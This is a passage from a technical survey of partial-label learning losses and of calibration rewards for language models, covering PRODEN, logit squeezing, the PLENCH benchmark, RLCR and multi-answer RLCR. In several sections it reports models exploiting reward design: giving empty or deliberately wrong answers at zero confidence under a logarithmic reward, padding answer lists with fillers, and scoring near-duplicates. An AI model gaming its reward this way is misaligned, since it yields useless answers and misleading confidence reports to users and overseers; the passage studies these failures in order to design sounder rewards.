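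They prove that the infimum loss recovers the right answer if, for each question, that answer is the only one in every set that annotators ever mark. The example fails this condition because no answer belongs to all three of {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. If A were certain, annotators would use only {A, B} and {A, C}. The logarithmic version of picking would then correctly give (1, 0, 0), while averaging would still give (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

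The method is overconfident because, of the many hidden-answer probabilities that fit the same sets, Cabannes and colleagues choose the ones with the lowest expected loss, which are the least uncertain. This rule is sensible if every question has one certain answer. With the sets in the example, the least uncertain possibilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), so the method treats hesitation as coming from the annotators even where the question itself is uncertain.

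When the conditions for picking hold and every wrong answer is missing from at least half the sets, a classifier's error rate on the true answers is at most twice its expected infimum loss. In experiments on two standard datasets, picking and averaging did equally well when distractors were spread evenly over the classes, but picking did better when only the most common class had distractors. Picking also did better on a simulated measurement whose sign was missing 70% of the time. If a reading is known only to lie between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, averaging gives a target of zero, which is in neither range.

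Later papers disagree about the formula that Cour, Sapp and Taskar used in training. Lv and colleagues describe a loss that raises the average score of the candidates and lowers the scores of the other answers. Wen, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraged Weighted Loss for Partial Label Learning*, describe it the same way in their survey of earlier work, but their formula uses the highest candidate score instead of the average. According to Cabannes and colleagues, Cour, Sapp and Taskar's 2011 paper proved that its training loss leads to the right classifier, a result that again concerns the top answer.

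### Weights that follow the model's own beliefs

Most recent methods start by averaging and then shift weight towards the candidates to which the model gives higher probability. The best known is PRODEN, short for progressive identification, which Lv and others published in 2020. It starts with equal weights and, as training proceeds, replaces them with the model's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one across the candidates. Lv and colleagues trace this reweighting to Jin and Ghahramani's 2002 method.

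In the example, equal weights first give the report (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). For the set {A, B}, the new weights are 0.45/0.75 = 0.60 on A and 0.40 on B. For {A, C}, they are 0.64 and 0.36, and for {B, C}, 0.55 and 0.45. With these weights, the best report assigns 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.56 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.19 to C. Further rounds give (0.64, 0.21, 0.14) and (0.70, 0.18, 0.11), and the reports gradually approach the truth, (0.8, 0.2, 0).

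This works because these sets satisfy coarsening at random, and because the training steps are the same as those of the total-probability loss when the score is logarithmic and the weights are refreshed at every step. Wang and colleagues cite a related result by Wu and colleagues that the weighted loss would have the same expected value as an ordinary loss on true answers if the weights came from the true probabilities.

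The weights come only from the model's own probabilities, so an early mistake can last. If the model gives B zero probability, B gets no weight, and the model settles at about (0.83, 0, 0.17). If B has a tiny probability instead, that probability grows by only about 20% per round at first. At that rate, it would take more than 60 rounds to rise from one in a million to one in ten.

Wen and colleagues describe PRODEN differently, as a loss that counts only the best-scoring candidate. They add that PRODEN's proof of consistency covers only questions with one certain answer. The two descriptions have different consequences for honesty. In the example, sharing the weight in proportion to the model's beliefs leads to 0.8 for A, while giving all of it to the best-scoring candidate leads to 0.9.

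Their own *leveraged weighted loss* also uses the answers outside the set. Let g_z be the network's raw score for answer z, w_z a weight, and ψ a decreasing function such as 1/(1 + e^g). The loss for a set S is

Σ_{z in S} w_z ψ(g_z) + β Σ_{z not in S} w_z ψ(−g_z).

The first sum falls as the candidates' scores rise, and the second falls as the other scores drop. The leverage β sets the balance between them. Setting β to zero is risky because the loss then rewards high scores for distractors and never penalises high scores for non-candidates.

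Wen and colleagues derive the equivalent loss on true answers, but their formula appears to contain an error. If a wrong answer z is in the set with probability r_z, its average contribution is w_z[r_z ψ(g_z) + β(1 − r_z)ψ(−g_z)]. Their theorem has r_z in place of 1 − r_z, which is correct only when r_z = ½. They conclude that the loss pushes down the scores of the most common distractors hardest, but the corrected formula gives the opposite result. With β = 2, one of the values they recommend, the loss rewards a higher score for any distractor that appears in more than two thirds of the sets.

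In the example, each distractor appears half the time, so the two formulas agree. With equal weights and β = 2, the expected loss keeps falling as A's score rises and the scores of B and C drop. The model answers A, but its scores go to their extremes and do not reflect the 0.8. This is consistent with what Wen and colleagues set out to prove, that minimising the loss leads to the most accurate classifier.

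### Why an exactly proper loss can train badly

The virtual-label loss is the only one in the first table whose best report is the truth, but it causes trouble in training because it has no lower limit. For the set {A, B}, the loss is −ln p_A − ln p_B + ln p_C. If the model divides its remaining probability equally between A and B, the loss is −3.2 when p_C is 0.01 and −12.4 when p_C is one in a million.

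Over the whole population this does no harm, because {A, C} and {B, C} sets push p_C back up. But a training set usually contains only one mark per photograph, and a network flexible enough to recognise each training photograph can treat it separately. If a photograph is marked {A, B}, the network lowers the loss by splitting the probability evenly between A and B and pushing p_C towards zero. It can do the same for every photograph and make the training loss fall forever, without learning which candidate is true.

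Small samples cause a similar problem even if the network can't distinguish the photographs. Ten sets in the expected proportions would be five {A, B}, four {A, C} and one {B, C}. If chance produces six, three and one instead, the average weight on C is −0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, and the loss falls without limit as p_C approaches zero. With four, five and one, the best report is (0.8, 0, 0.2), which rules out B and gives C a one-in-five chance.

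The averaged virtual-label loss is an *unbiased risk estimator*, which equals the ordinary expected loss on average but can be far from it in any one sample. Chou, Niu, Lin and Sugiyama warned of this problem in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020), a study of labels that each rule out one wrong class. Later work cites it for its analysis of how unstable these estimators are in practice. Chou and colleagues proposed replacement losses that do have a lower limit, though Yoshida and colleagues point out that these are not guaranteed to be proper.

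Yoshida and colleagues looked for losses with both properties. They write the loss in terms of the network's raw scores, v, shifted so that they sum to zero. For a mark with virtual label ỹ, the loss is F(v) − ỹ · v. For cross-entropy, F(v) is the logarithm of the sum of e^v over the answers. They prove that the loss has a lower limit if

F(v) − max ỹ · v

has one, where the maximum is over all the possible marks. F must therefore grow at least as fast as the largest reward that any mark can offer for extreme scores. Cross-entropy fails this test. If the scores are (t, t, −2t) for a large t, F is about t + 0.69, but ỹ · v for the mark {A, B} is t + t + 2t = 4t. The loss is then about 0.69 − 3t, which keeps falling.

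The proposed remedy, *generalized logit squeezing*, adds (k/2) Σ |v_z|^α to F, where k is positive and α is greater than 1. With α = 2 and k = 0.1, this adds 0.3t² along the same line, so the loss there never drops below about −6.8.

A penalty on large scores would normally distort the probabilities, but the loss stays proper because the rule for turning scores into probabilities changes too. With α = 2, the reported probability is the usual softmax output plus k times the score. If the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and k = 0.1, the scores that minimize the expected loss are about (1.06, −0.12, −0.94). The softmax alone turns these into (0.69, 0.21, 0.09), and adding a tenth of each score gives (0.80, 0.20, 0.00). Developers who add the penalty but keep the ordinary softmax will have an underconfident model, even though its top answer is the same.

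Yoshida and colleagues tested the remedy on images that were each labelled with one randomly chosen wrong class. With three classes, such labels are equivalent to the sets in the example. Their experiments used ten classes, so the virtual label gives each of the nine remaining classes a weight of 1 and the excluded class a weight of −8. They compared the uncorrected loss with squeezing and with *gradient ascent*, an earlier fix that reverses the training step when the estimated loss for a class becomes negative. Gradient ascent gives the objective a lower limit but makes it improper. The table shows average percentage accuracy over 16 runs, with the standard penalty on large network weights at its default value.

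| Loss | Handwritten digits, linear model | Handwritten digits, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 81.5 | 83.1 | 28.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 78.6 | 87.9 | 34.4 |
| Logit squeezing | 83.8 | 88.6 | 49.7 |

The correction mattered most for ResNet-20, the most flexible of these models. For the linear model, tuning the standard weight penalty raised the uncorrected loss's accuracy to 83.6%, almost level with squeezing. In another test on CIFAR-10, accuracy improved as α decreased towards 1, then dropped sharply below 1, where the loss is neither proper nor bounded. The best of these CIFAR-10 results is still far below what training on true labels can achieve, and they measure accuracy rather than the quality of the probabilities.

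The same difficulty arises when developers ask yes-or-no questions about sets. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) ask an annotator whether the true answer is in a randomly chosen set of m answers. They prove that the ordinary expected loss is m times the average loss over the set after a "yes", minus (m − 1) times the average loss over the set after a "no".

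With three answers and random pairs, the "yes" replies produce the same candidate sets as before, so the average loss puts weights of (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) on A, B and C. After a "no", the pair contains the two wrong answers, and the weights are (0.10, 0.40, 0.50). Doubling the first list and subtracting the second gives (0.80, 0.20, 0). The "no" replies supply exactly the correction that averaging lacks, but subtracting their loss can make the estimate negative in a finite sample. Su and colleagues replace negative values with zero or with their absolute values. This makes the estimate biased, but the bias disappears as the data grow. In their simulations, the modified estimate was much more reliable when the original loss became unstable.

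*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives up unbiasedness from the start. The method calculates the average loss that an always-correct classifier would have in each group of marked items, then trains the classifier to match those averages. The objective is a sum of absolute differences, so it can't be negative. But the guarantee assumes that the input always determines the answer, and it needs a symmetric loss, which excludes cross-entropy. Like picking, the method is designed to find an answer that is certain, not to report that A has an 80% chance.

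### Accuracy on human candidate sets

In most of these experiments, researchers hid the true labels with their own random process. PLENCH, the 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, also uses candidate sets that people made. It compares 27 algorithms on 11 datasets, including two versions of the crowdsourced CIFAR-10 labels. The "Aggregate" version combines all ten workers' labels, and its sets contain 4.87 of the ten classes on average and omit the true class only 0.13% of the time. The "Vaguest" version keeps only the largest single set, and its sets average 3.49 classes and omit the true class 17.56% of the time.

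The table shows the percentage accuracy of selected methods with a ResNet classifier. Wang and colleagues chose each method's settings without using true labels.

| Method | Treatment of the set | Aggregate | Vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | Weights follow the model's probabilities | 86 | 75 |
| CAVL | All weight on one candidate | 68 | 64 |
| CC | Total-probability loss | 81 | 72 |
| ABS-GCE | Average of generalized cross-entropy | 74 | 75 |
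| ABS-MAE | Average of absolute error | 55 | 56 |
| LWS | Leveraged weighted loss | 55 | 60 |
| GA | Negative weights with gradient ascent | 38 | 34 |
| NN | Negative weights, estimate kept above zero | 31 | 33 |
| DIRK | Adds distillation and contrastive learning | 86 | 80 |

The two methods with negative weights did worst in the table. This isn't a clean test of instability, because both methods also assume random distractors, and the workers' distractors were not random. With the logarithmic score, PRODEN and CC have the same best report, so the five-point gap between them on Aggregate must come from how training proceeds. The results for ABS-GCE support part of the case for averaging. Lv and colleagues had found that ABS-GCE could match PRODEN on complete sets and beat it when sets often missed the true answer. On the workers' labels, ABS-GCE roughly matched PRODEN on Vaguest but was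 12 points behind on Aggregate.

The ranking also depended on the criterion used to choose each method's settings. Wang and colleagues compared several, including the *covering rate*, which is the share of held-out items for which the model's top answer is in the candidate set. If every distractor has the same probability c of being in a set, the accuracy is (covering rate − c)/(1 − c), so the model with the higher covering rate is also more accurate. In the three-answer example, always answering A has a covering rate of 0.9, and the formula gives the correct accuracy, (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

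Their second criterion, *approximated accuracy*, averages a score over all items. If the model's top answer is in the item's set, the score is that answer's reported probability divided by the set's total probability. Otherwise the score is zero. On average, this equals the true accuracy if coarsening at random holds and the model's probabilities are right. Wang and colleagues warn that the criterion may not suit losses that are not strictly proper, such as the leveraged weighted loss. The next table applies it to the example, where all these models answer A and are right 80% of the time.

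| Training loss | Reported probability of A | Approximated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of logarithmic losses | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Virtual labels | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Picking, with B second | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average of absolute errors | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Developers who select models this way will favour overconfident ones. The criterion also led to some very poor choices in the benchmark. With the ResNet classifier on Aggregate, LWS had an accuracy of 55% when Wang and colleagues selected its settings by covering rate and 26% when they used approximated accuracy. The same change reduced the accuracy of another method, MCL-MSE, from 61% to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

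The best method also depended on the criterion used to choose the settings. With a DenseNet classifier on Vaguest, ABS-GCE came first with 73.3% when the researchers used covering rate, DIRK with 71.1% when they used approximated accuracy, and IDGP with 73.0% when they used true labels. These leads are small compared with the variation between runs, so they give little reason to prefer one of the three. The large gaps in the table are more informative. PRODEN was consistently strong, and several simple methods did as well as much more elaborate ones.

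Wang and colleagues' comparison reports accuracy but not calibration. CIFAR-10 is also an easy case for methods that concentrate probability on one answer, because most of its images clearly show a single class. An accuracy of 86% there does not show whether a model trained with PRODEN would assign 80% probability to an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

### Measurements of confidence

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibratable Disambiguation Loss for Multi-Instance Partial-Label Learning*, did measure calibration, in a harder setting where each training example is a bag of several items with one candidate set for the whole bag. In pathology, for example, the items are patches of a tissue image, and only some of them show the tissue that the label names. The candidates come from crowdworkers, who are cheaper than pathologists. Confidence matters here because hospitals could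 use it to decide which images a specialist should review.

Tang and colleagues tested three existing methods, DEMIPL, ELIMIPL and MIPLMA, which all try to identify the true candidate during training. On one of the test sets, the confidence of all three clustered around 0.25 regardless of the image, and their calibration error was high. Averaging also produces low, nearly uniform confidence in the three-answer example, but the paper's diagrams don't establish that the cause is the same.

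Tang and colleagues tried two versions of *focal loss*, which improves calibration when the true labels are known, but neither solved the problem. Focal loss multiplies the logarithmic score by a factor that depends on the reported probability p. They applied it to each candidate and weighted the result by the model's current estimate of how likely that candidate was to be correct. The factor (1 − p)^γ, where γ is a positive setting, made the model much less confident than its accuracy justified, while (1 + p)^γ made it much too confident. Both versions were also less accurate than ELIMIPL, which had reached 90.27% on the same data.

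Their own loss uses the gap between the model's highest-scoring candidate and the next-highest answer, whether or not that answer is in the candidate set. The loss pushes the model to widen a small gap, but once the gap is large, further confidence reduces the loss by less. Tang and colleagues report that adding it to existing methods improved accuracy and calibration on artificial and real datasets. Their theoretical bound relates the model's confidence to its *pseudo-labels*, the weights that training assigns to the candidates. If those weights settle on the wrong candidate, a model can match them closely and still be wrong, so the evidence for better calibration is the measurements against true labels.

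## Scoring confidence when several answers are right

A photograph of a sled dog has several right answers, and Carla judges only the one she is shown. A language model can propose "husky" or "dog" and state the probability that she will accept it. Training should encourage the model both to pick an answer she is likely to accept and to report that probability honestly, but an acceptability reward alone encourages only the first.

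Damani and colleagues combine the two aims in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let c be 1 if the annotator accepts the answer and 0 if she rejects it, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is the acceptability reward minus a Brier loss:

R = c − (q − c)².

At a confidence of 0.9, an accepted answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a rejected one earns −0.81. If the acceptance probability is a, the expected Brier loss is a(1 − a) + (q − a)², so the expected reward is

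a − a(1 − a) − (q − a)² = a² − (q − a)².

The last term is zero only when the reported confidence q equals the acceptance probability a, so an honest report is best for any given answer. An honestly reported answer earns a² on average, so the best answer is the one most likely to be accepted. If "husky" is accepted with probability 0.9 and "wolf" with probability 0.4, honest reports earn 0.81 and 0.16 on average. Claiming a confidence of 0.9 for "wolf" lowers its expected reward to 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09.

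This derivation does not depend on how many other answers are right. If "dog" also has an acceptance probability of 0.9, it has the same expected reward as "husky", 0.81. But squaring weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the acceptance probability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. With a plain acceptability reward, both changes add 0.1.

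### Why the score must be bounded

Without the acceptability reward, an honest report scores −a(1 − a), which is zero whether the annotator is certain to accept the answer or certain to reject it. A hopeless answer with a confidence of 0 therefore scores as well as a perfect one. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for correctness. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence. When they applied the reward only to the text after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

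Adding the acceptability reward solves the problem for the Brier loss but not for the logarithmic loss. With the logarithmic loss, the average reward for an honest report is a + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

| Acceptance probability | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
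| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Suppose the model's best answer has an acceptance probability of one half. Under the logarithmic score it earns −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be rejected, reported with confidence 0, earns 0. The model therefore scores higher by choosing a wrong answer, unless it has an answer with an acceptance probability above about 0.65.

Damani and colleagues' theorem gives the general condition. Let λ be the reward for an accepted answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the losses for reporting p when the annotator accepts or rejects. If S is proper, the honest report is best for every answer. A more acceptable answer, honestly reported, never earns less than a less acceptable one if and only if

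S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

When an answer's acceptance probability rises by a small amount, the expected acceptability reward rises by λ times that amount, and the same share of cases moves from the loss S(p, 0) to the loss S(p, 1). The honest report also shifts slightly, but this barely changes the expected loss because the report already minimized it.

For the Brier loss, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. With λ = 5, the problem remains only for answers with acceptance probabilities below about 0.02, but no finite λ removes it entirely. Restricting reports to between 0.001 and 0.999 would cap the difference at 6.9, so λ = 7 would be enough.

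A bounded score can still fail if developers give it too much weight. If the Brier loss is given a weight of two, an honest report earns 2a² − a, which is negative when a is below one half. Developers who increase the weight on calibration to make confidence reports more honest could therefore bring back deliberate wrong answers.

The theorem assumes that each possible answer has a fixed probability of success, given the information available to the model. It applies to any yes-or-no signal, including human approval and a match with a reference answer. With human approval, the honest confidence to report is the probability that the annotator approves the answer, which reflects any mistakes the annotator makes. The theorem identifies which responses have the highest expected reward but does not guarantee that training will find them.

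Damani and colleagues tested the prediction about the logarithmic score on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right, and give a confidence of 0. Trained with the Brier loss, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02. Trained with the logarithmic loss, it answered "−1" almost every time, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

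On real questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version did not collapse. It was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suggest that collapse depends on the data and model size. The artificial task makes collapse easy to discover because the prompt includes a wrong answer and most honest predictions have a negative expected reward.

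### Calibration before and after training

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions after removing none, one or both of the key paragraphs, so that the answers to some questions were much less certain than others. They trained a separate model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives calibration errors for the original model, models trained on correctness alone and models trained with RLCR.

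| Model and training data | Test questions | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | Five other datasets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

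On the kind of question used in training, RLCR's accuracy was within one percentage point of correctness-only training for every model. Its confidence scores were much less reliable on unfamiliar questions, and the improvement for Qwen3-8B was small even on familiar ones.

A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model was right, did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07. On mathematics it matched RLCR's 0.10 and was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. But it requires developers to train and run a second large model.

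Most of these tests have one reference answer, which allows an extra check. If a model gives several different answers to the same question, and only one can be right, its confidences in them should sum to at most one. RLCR's sums were close to one on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets. The check doesn't apply to answers like "husky" and "dog", which can both be right.

### Several answers in one response

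Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence. If c_i is 1 when answer i is acceptable and q_i is its stated confidence, the reward for Multi-Answer RLCR is

Σ c_i − (1/K) Σ (q_i − c_i)².

The first sum, the set reward, counts the acceptable answers in the list. The second term is the average Brier loss. With K = 1, the formula is the same as RLCR's.

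Each confidence appears only in its own squared term, so its best value is that answer's acceptance probability, a_i. These best values can sum to more than one when a question has several right answers. If only one answer is right, their sum can't exceed one, and Puri and colleagues withhold a separate reward for correct formatting when the stated confidences add up to more than that.

An answer whose stated confidence equals its acceptance probability a_i adds a_i − a_i(1 − a_i)/K to the expected reward. This amount rises with a_i, so the best list contains the K answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. Dividing by K also reduces the penalty for false confidence. Overstating one confidence by 0.3 lowers the expected reward by 0.09 in RLCR but by only 0.03 in a list of three.

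### Padding the list

The Brier term alone rewards a model for replacing good answers with ones that are sure to be rejected. Suppose a model must give three answers and has three good candidates, each with an acceptance probability of 0.5. If it gives all three with a confidence of 0.5, the average Brier loss is 0.25. Replacing two of them with answers that are sure to be rejected, at a confidence of 0, lowers the average to 0.083, and replacing all three lowers it to zero.

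| List of three | Expected set reward | Average Brier loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers at 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| One answer at 0.5, two fillers | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| Three fillers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the set reward included, each replacement lowers the total. This removes the incentive to pad if the list length is fixed, but not if the model can choose it. A single answer with an acceptance probability of 0.5 earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Adding two fillers leaves the set reward unchanged but averages the same Brier loss over three answers, so the total rises to 0.417. With nine fillers, it is 0.475.

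Puri and colleagues avoid this by asking for exactly K distinct answers and giving no reward to a response that repeats one. For lists of variable length, developers could sum the Brier losses instead of averaging them. Each answer with an honest confidence would then add a_i² to the expected reward, and a filler would add nothing. Subtracting 0.09 for each answer would make an answer worth listing only if its acceptance probability is above 0.3.

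Fixed-length lists can still lower the average Brier loss without making the model's confidence in its first answer more accurate. If a question has one plausible answer and the model must give three, the two filler answers are easy to score well on. For this reason, Puri and colleagues don't compare their whole-list averages with the results of single-answer models.

### Diagnoses, questions and programs

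Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question on three datasets. DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and lists the plausible diagnoses. A modified HotpotQA has one right answer per question, but one or both of the key paragraphs are missing. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, where different programs can pass the same tests. For comparison, they trained models to give one answer and sampled three responses from each.

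Each cell in the next table gives the result for single-answer training, then for multi-answer training. The paper's formula defines the first measure as a share of the list, but the values appear to be counts because some exceed one.

| Dataset | Reward | Correct answers per set of three | First answer correct | Words or word pieces generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Correctness only | 0.62 → 0.79 | 50% → 42% | 1,191 → 677 |
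| DDXPlus | With Brier loss | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 0.17 → 0.27 | 19% → 19% | 1,466 → 544 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier loss | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 1,782 → 622 |
| MBPP | Correctness only | 0.98 → 1.35 | 29% → 49% | 512 → 235 |
| MBPP | With Brier loss | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 518 → 251 |

Multi-answer training produced more correct answers with less text on every dataset. But on DDXPlus, it lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 12 percentage points with the Brier loss and 8 points without it. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put its best diagnosis first. A hospital system that shows only one diagnosis would do better with the single-answer model.

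The calibration results also vary between datasets. Each cell gives the calibration error for correctness-only training, then for training with the Brier loss. The last column compares the model's confidence that at least one answer is right with how often that was true.

| Dataset | Single-answer model | First of three | All three answers | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.34 → 0.02 | 0.16 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.13 → 0.02 |
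| HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.13 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| MBPP | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.54 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.26 |

The method works well on DDXPlus, but on HotpotQA the Brier loss made little difference to the multi-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that, even after training, the model tended to make its three confidences sum to one. The right answer was in the list less than 30% of the time, so the sum should usually have been far lower. The confidences in their two sample responses for DDXPlus also sum to exactly one, although several diagnoses can be right. In one response, the model gives pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20, and both are on the list of correct diagnoses.

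### What the reward leaves unscored

The Brier term covers only the answers in the list. If a model proposes "husky" and never mentions "dog", its reward doesn't depend on the probability it would assign to "dog". The set reward encourages the model to find acceptable answers, but the model never has to report an estimate of how many it has missed. When exactly one answer is right, one minus the sum of the confidences is the implied chance that the list has missed it, but this doesn't hold when several can be right.

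The reward also doesn't account for dependence between answers. To calculate the confidence that at least one answer is right, Puri and colleagues treat the answers as independent and subtract the product of the (1 − q_i) from one. For acceptance probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79. In the earlier example of two groups of annotators with identical acceptance probabilities, the true chance that at least one of A and C was acceptable was 1 in the first group and 0.8 in the second. A model can therefore report the correct probability for each answer and still have the wrong confidence that at least one is right.

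Developers could also ask the model for the probability that at least one answer is acceptable and subtract a Brier loss on it, provided the same annotator judges the whole list. The weight on this loss would have to be small. If one of three answers has a 0.1 probability of acceptance and the others have none, a full-weight loss makes the expected reward for honest confidence 0.1 − 0.09/3 − 0.09 = −0.02. The model would do better to give three answers with no chance of acceptance, which would earn 0.

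Near-duplicates are also a problem because the set reward can count them as separate correct answers. On MBPP, Puri and colleagues count two programs as distinct if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differ. In their example of a diverse response, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, but one stores the text in variables first. If both pass the tests, the set reward counts two correct answers. A reworded version of a program with a 0.9 chance of passing is worth about twice as much as a new idea with a 0.5 chance.

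The answers collected for one medical question include "pleurisy" and "pleuritis", two names for the same condition. The exact-match test on DDXPlus would usually reject one of them, but a human annotator might accept both.

In long tasks, scoring only a final confidence also leaves the earlier steps unscored. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score the chance of eventual success that a model states after each step. They prove that a weighted sum of strictly proper scores is strictly proper for the whole series of forecasts if every weight is positive and fixed in advance. If developers count runs that reach a step limit without a verdict as failures, the best report becomes the chance of succeeding before the limit.

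### How training can miss the honest report

Even a strictly proper reward can lead to dishonest reports if the training algorithm changes it. RLCR uses GRPO, a common algorithm that subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each response's reward. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used a logarithmic reward to train Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

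The division gives outcomes different weights. When most reports are above one half, rewards vary more after a "no" than after a "yes", so dividing shrinks the penalties for a "no" more. If the spread is twice as large after a "no", the best report for an event with a true probability of 0.7 is 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3) = 0.82. As the reports rise, the imbalance grows and pushes them higher still. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves more generally that the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Damani and colleagues leave out the division, as do Puri and colleagues.

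The choice of score also affects calibration. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model to forecast news events with each of five strictly proper scores as the reward. The calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with a logarithmic score restricted to reports between 0.001 and 0.999, to 0.057 with the Brier score, and only to 0.095 with a score weighted toward probabilities near one half. The main comparison used one training run per score, so small differences may be due to chance.

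These rewards have no correctness term and don't need one, because the question fixes the event and the model can't switch to an easier one. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* had already used a pure Brier reward for forecasting in 2025. One version of its reward scored a missing or unreadable forecast at −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5, so a model could not gain by refusing to forecast.

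Many models start with a narrow range of confidences. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. They prove that the push training gives each confidence is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model states either 0.3 or 0.9, and the correct confidence is 0.3. The push towards 0.3 is about 250 times as strong if the model already states it half the time as if it states it once in a thousand responses.

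In tests of RLCR on Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Training the model on examples with a wide range of confidences before using RLCR reduced the average calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics tests and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight other tests.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to having the model write its confidence as text. A model that reports 0.6 and 0.8 equally often when its true chance of being right is 0.7 has an expected Brier loss 0.01 higher than one that always reports 0.7. Settling on one number avoids this extra loss, but in practice models end up using the same few numbers for right and wrong answers. Fan and colleagues instead read the confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved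 symbols. The confidence can then take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration rewards reduce accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 40.0% after correctness-only training and 32.8% after RLCR. But RLCR was more accurate on three of their five mathematics tests, and its average across the five was only 0.9 points lower. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained the same model on the same collection of problems and found RLCR slightly more accurate on average.

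Ma and colleagues prove that accuracy and calibration can conflict when a model is overconfident. The model can lower its average confidence by stating lower numbers or by producing more low-confidence answers, which are more often wrong. They therefore train the answer and the confidence with separate rewards. On AIME 2024, this gave an accuracy of 41.6% and a calibration error of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

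Their confidence reward is not proper, however, so the low measured error doesn't guarantee that a model maximizes its reward by reporting its true confidence. The reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the response's own correctness with the share of correct responses in its group. With equal weights and a true probability of 0.7, the target is about 0.85 for a correct response and 0.35 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which it has produced, its best report is 0.85 rather than 0.7.

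Fan and colleagues use a similar mixed target with a squared loss. This corrects this example because the average target is 0.7. But they acknowledge that when the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, the mixed target pulls its confidence towards the average for the question.

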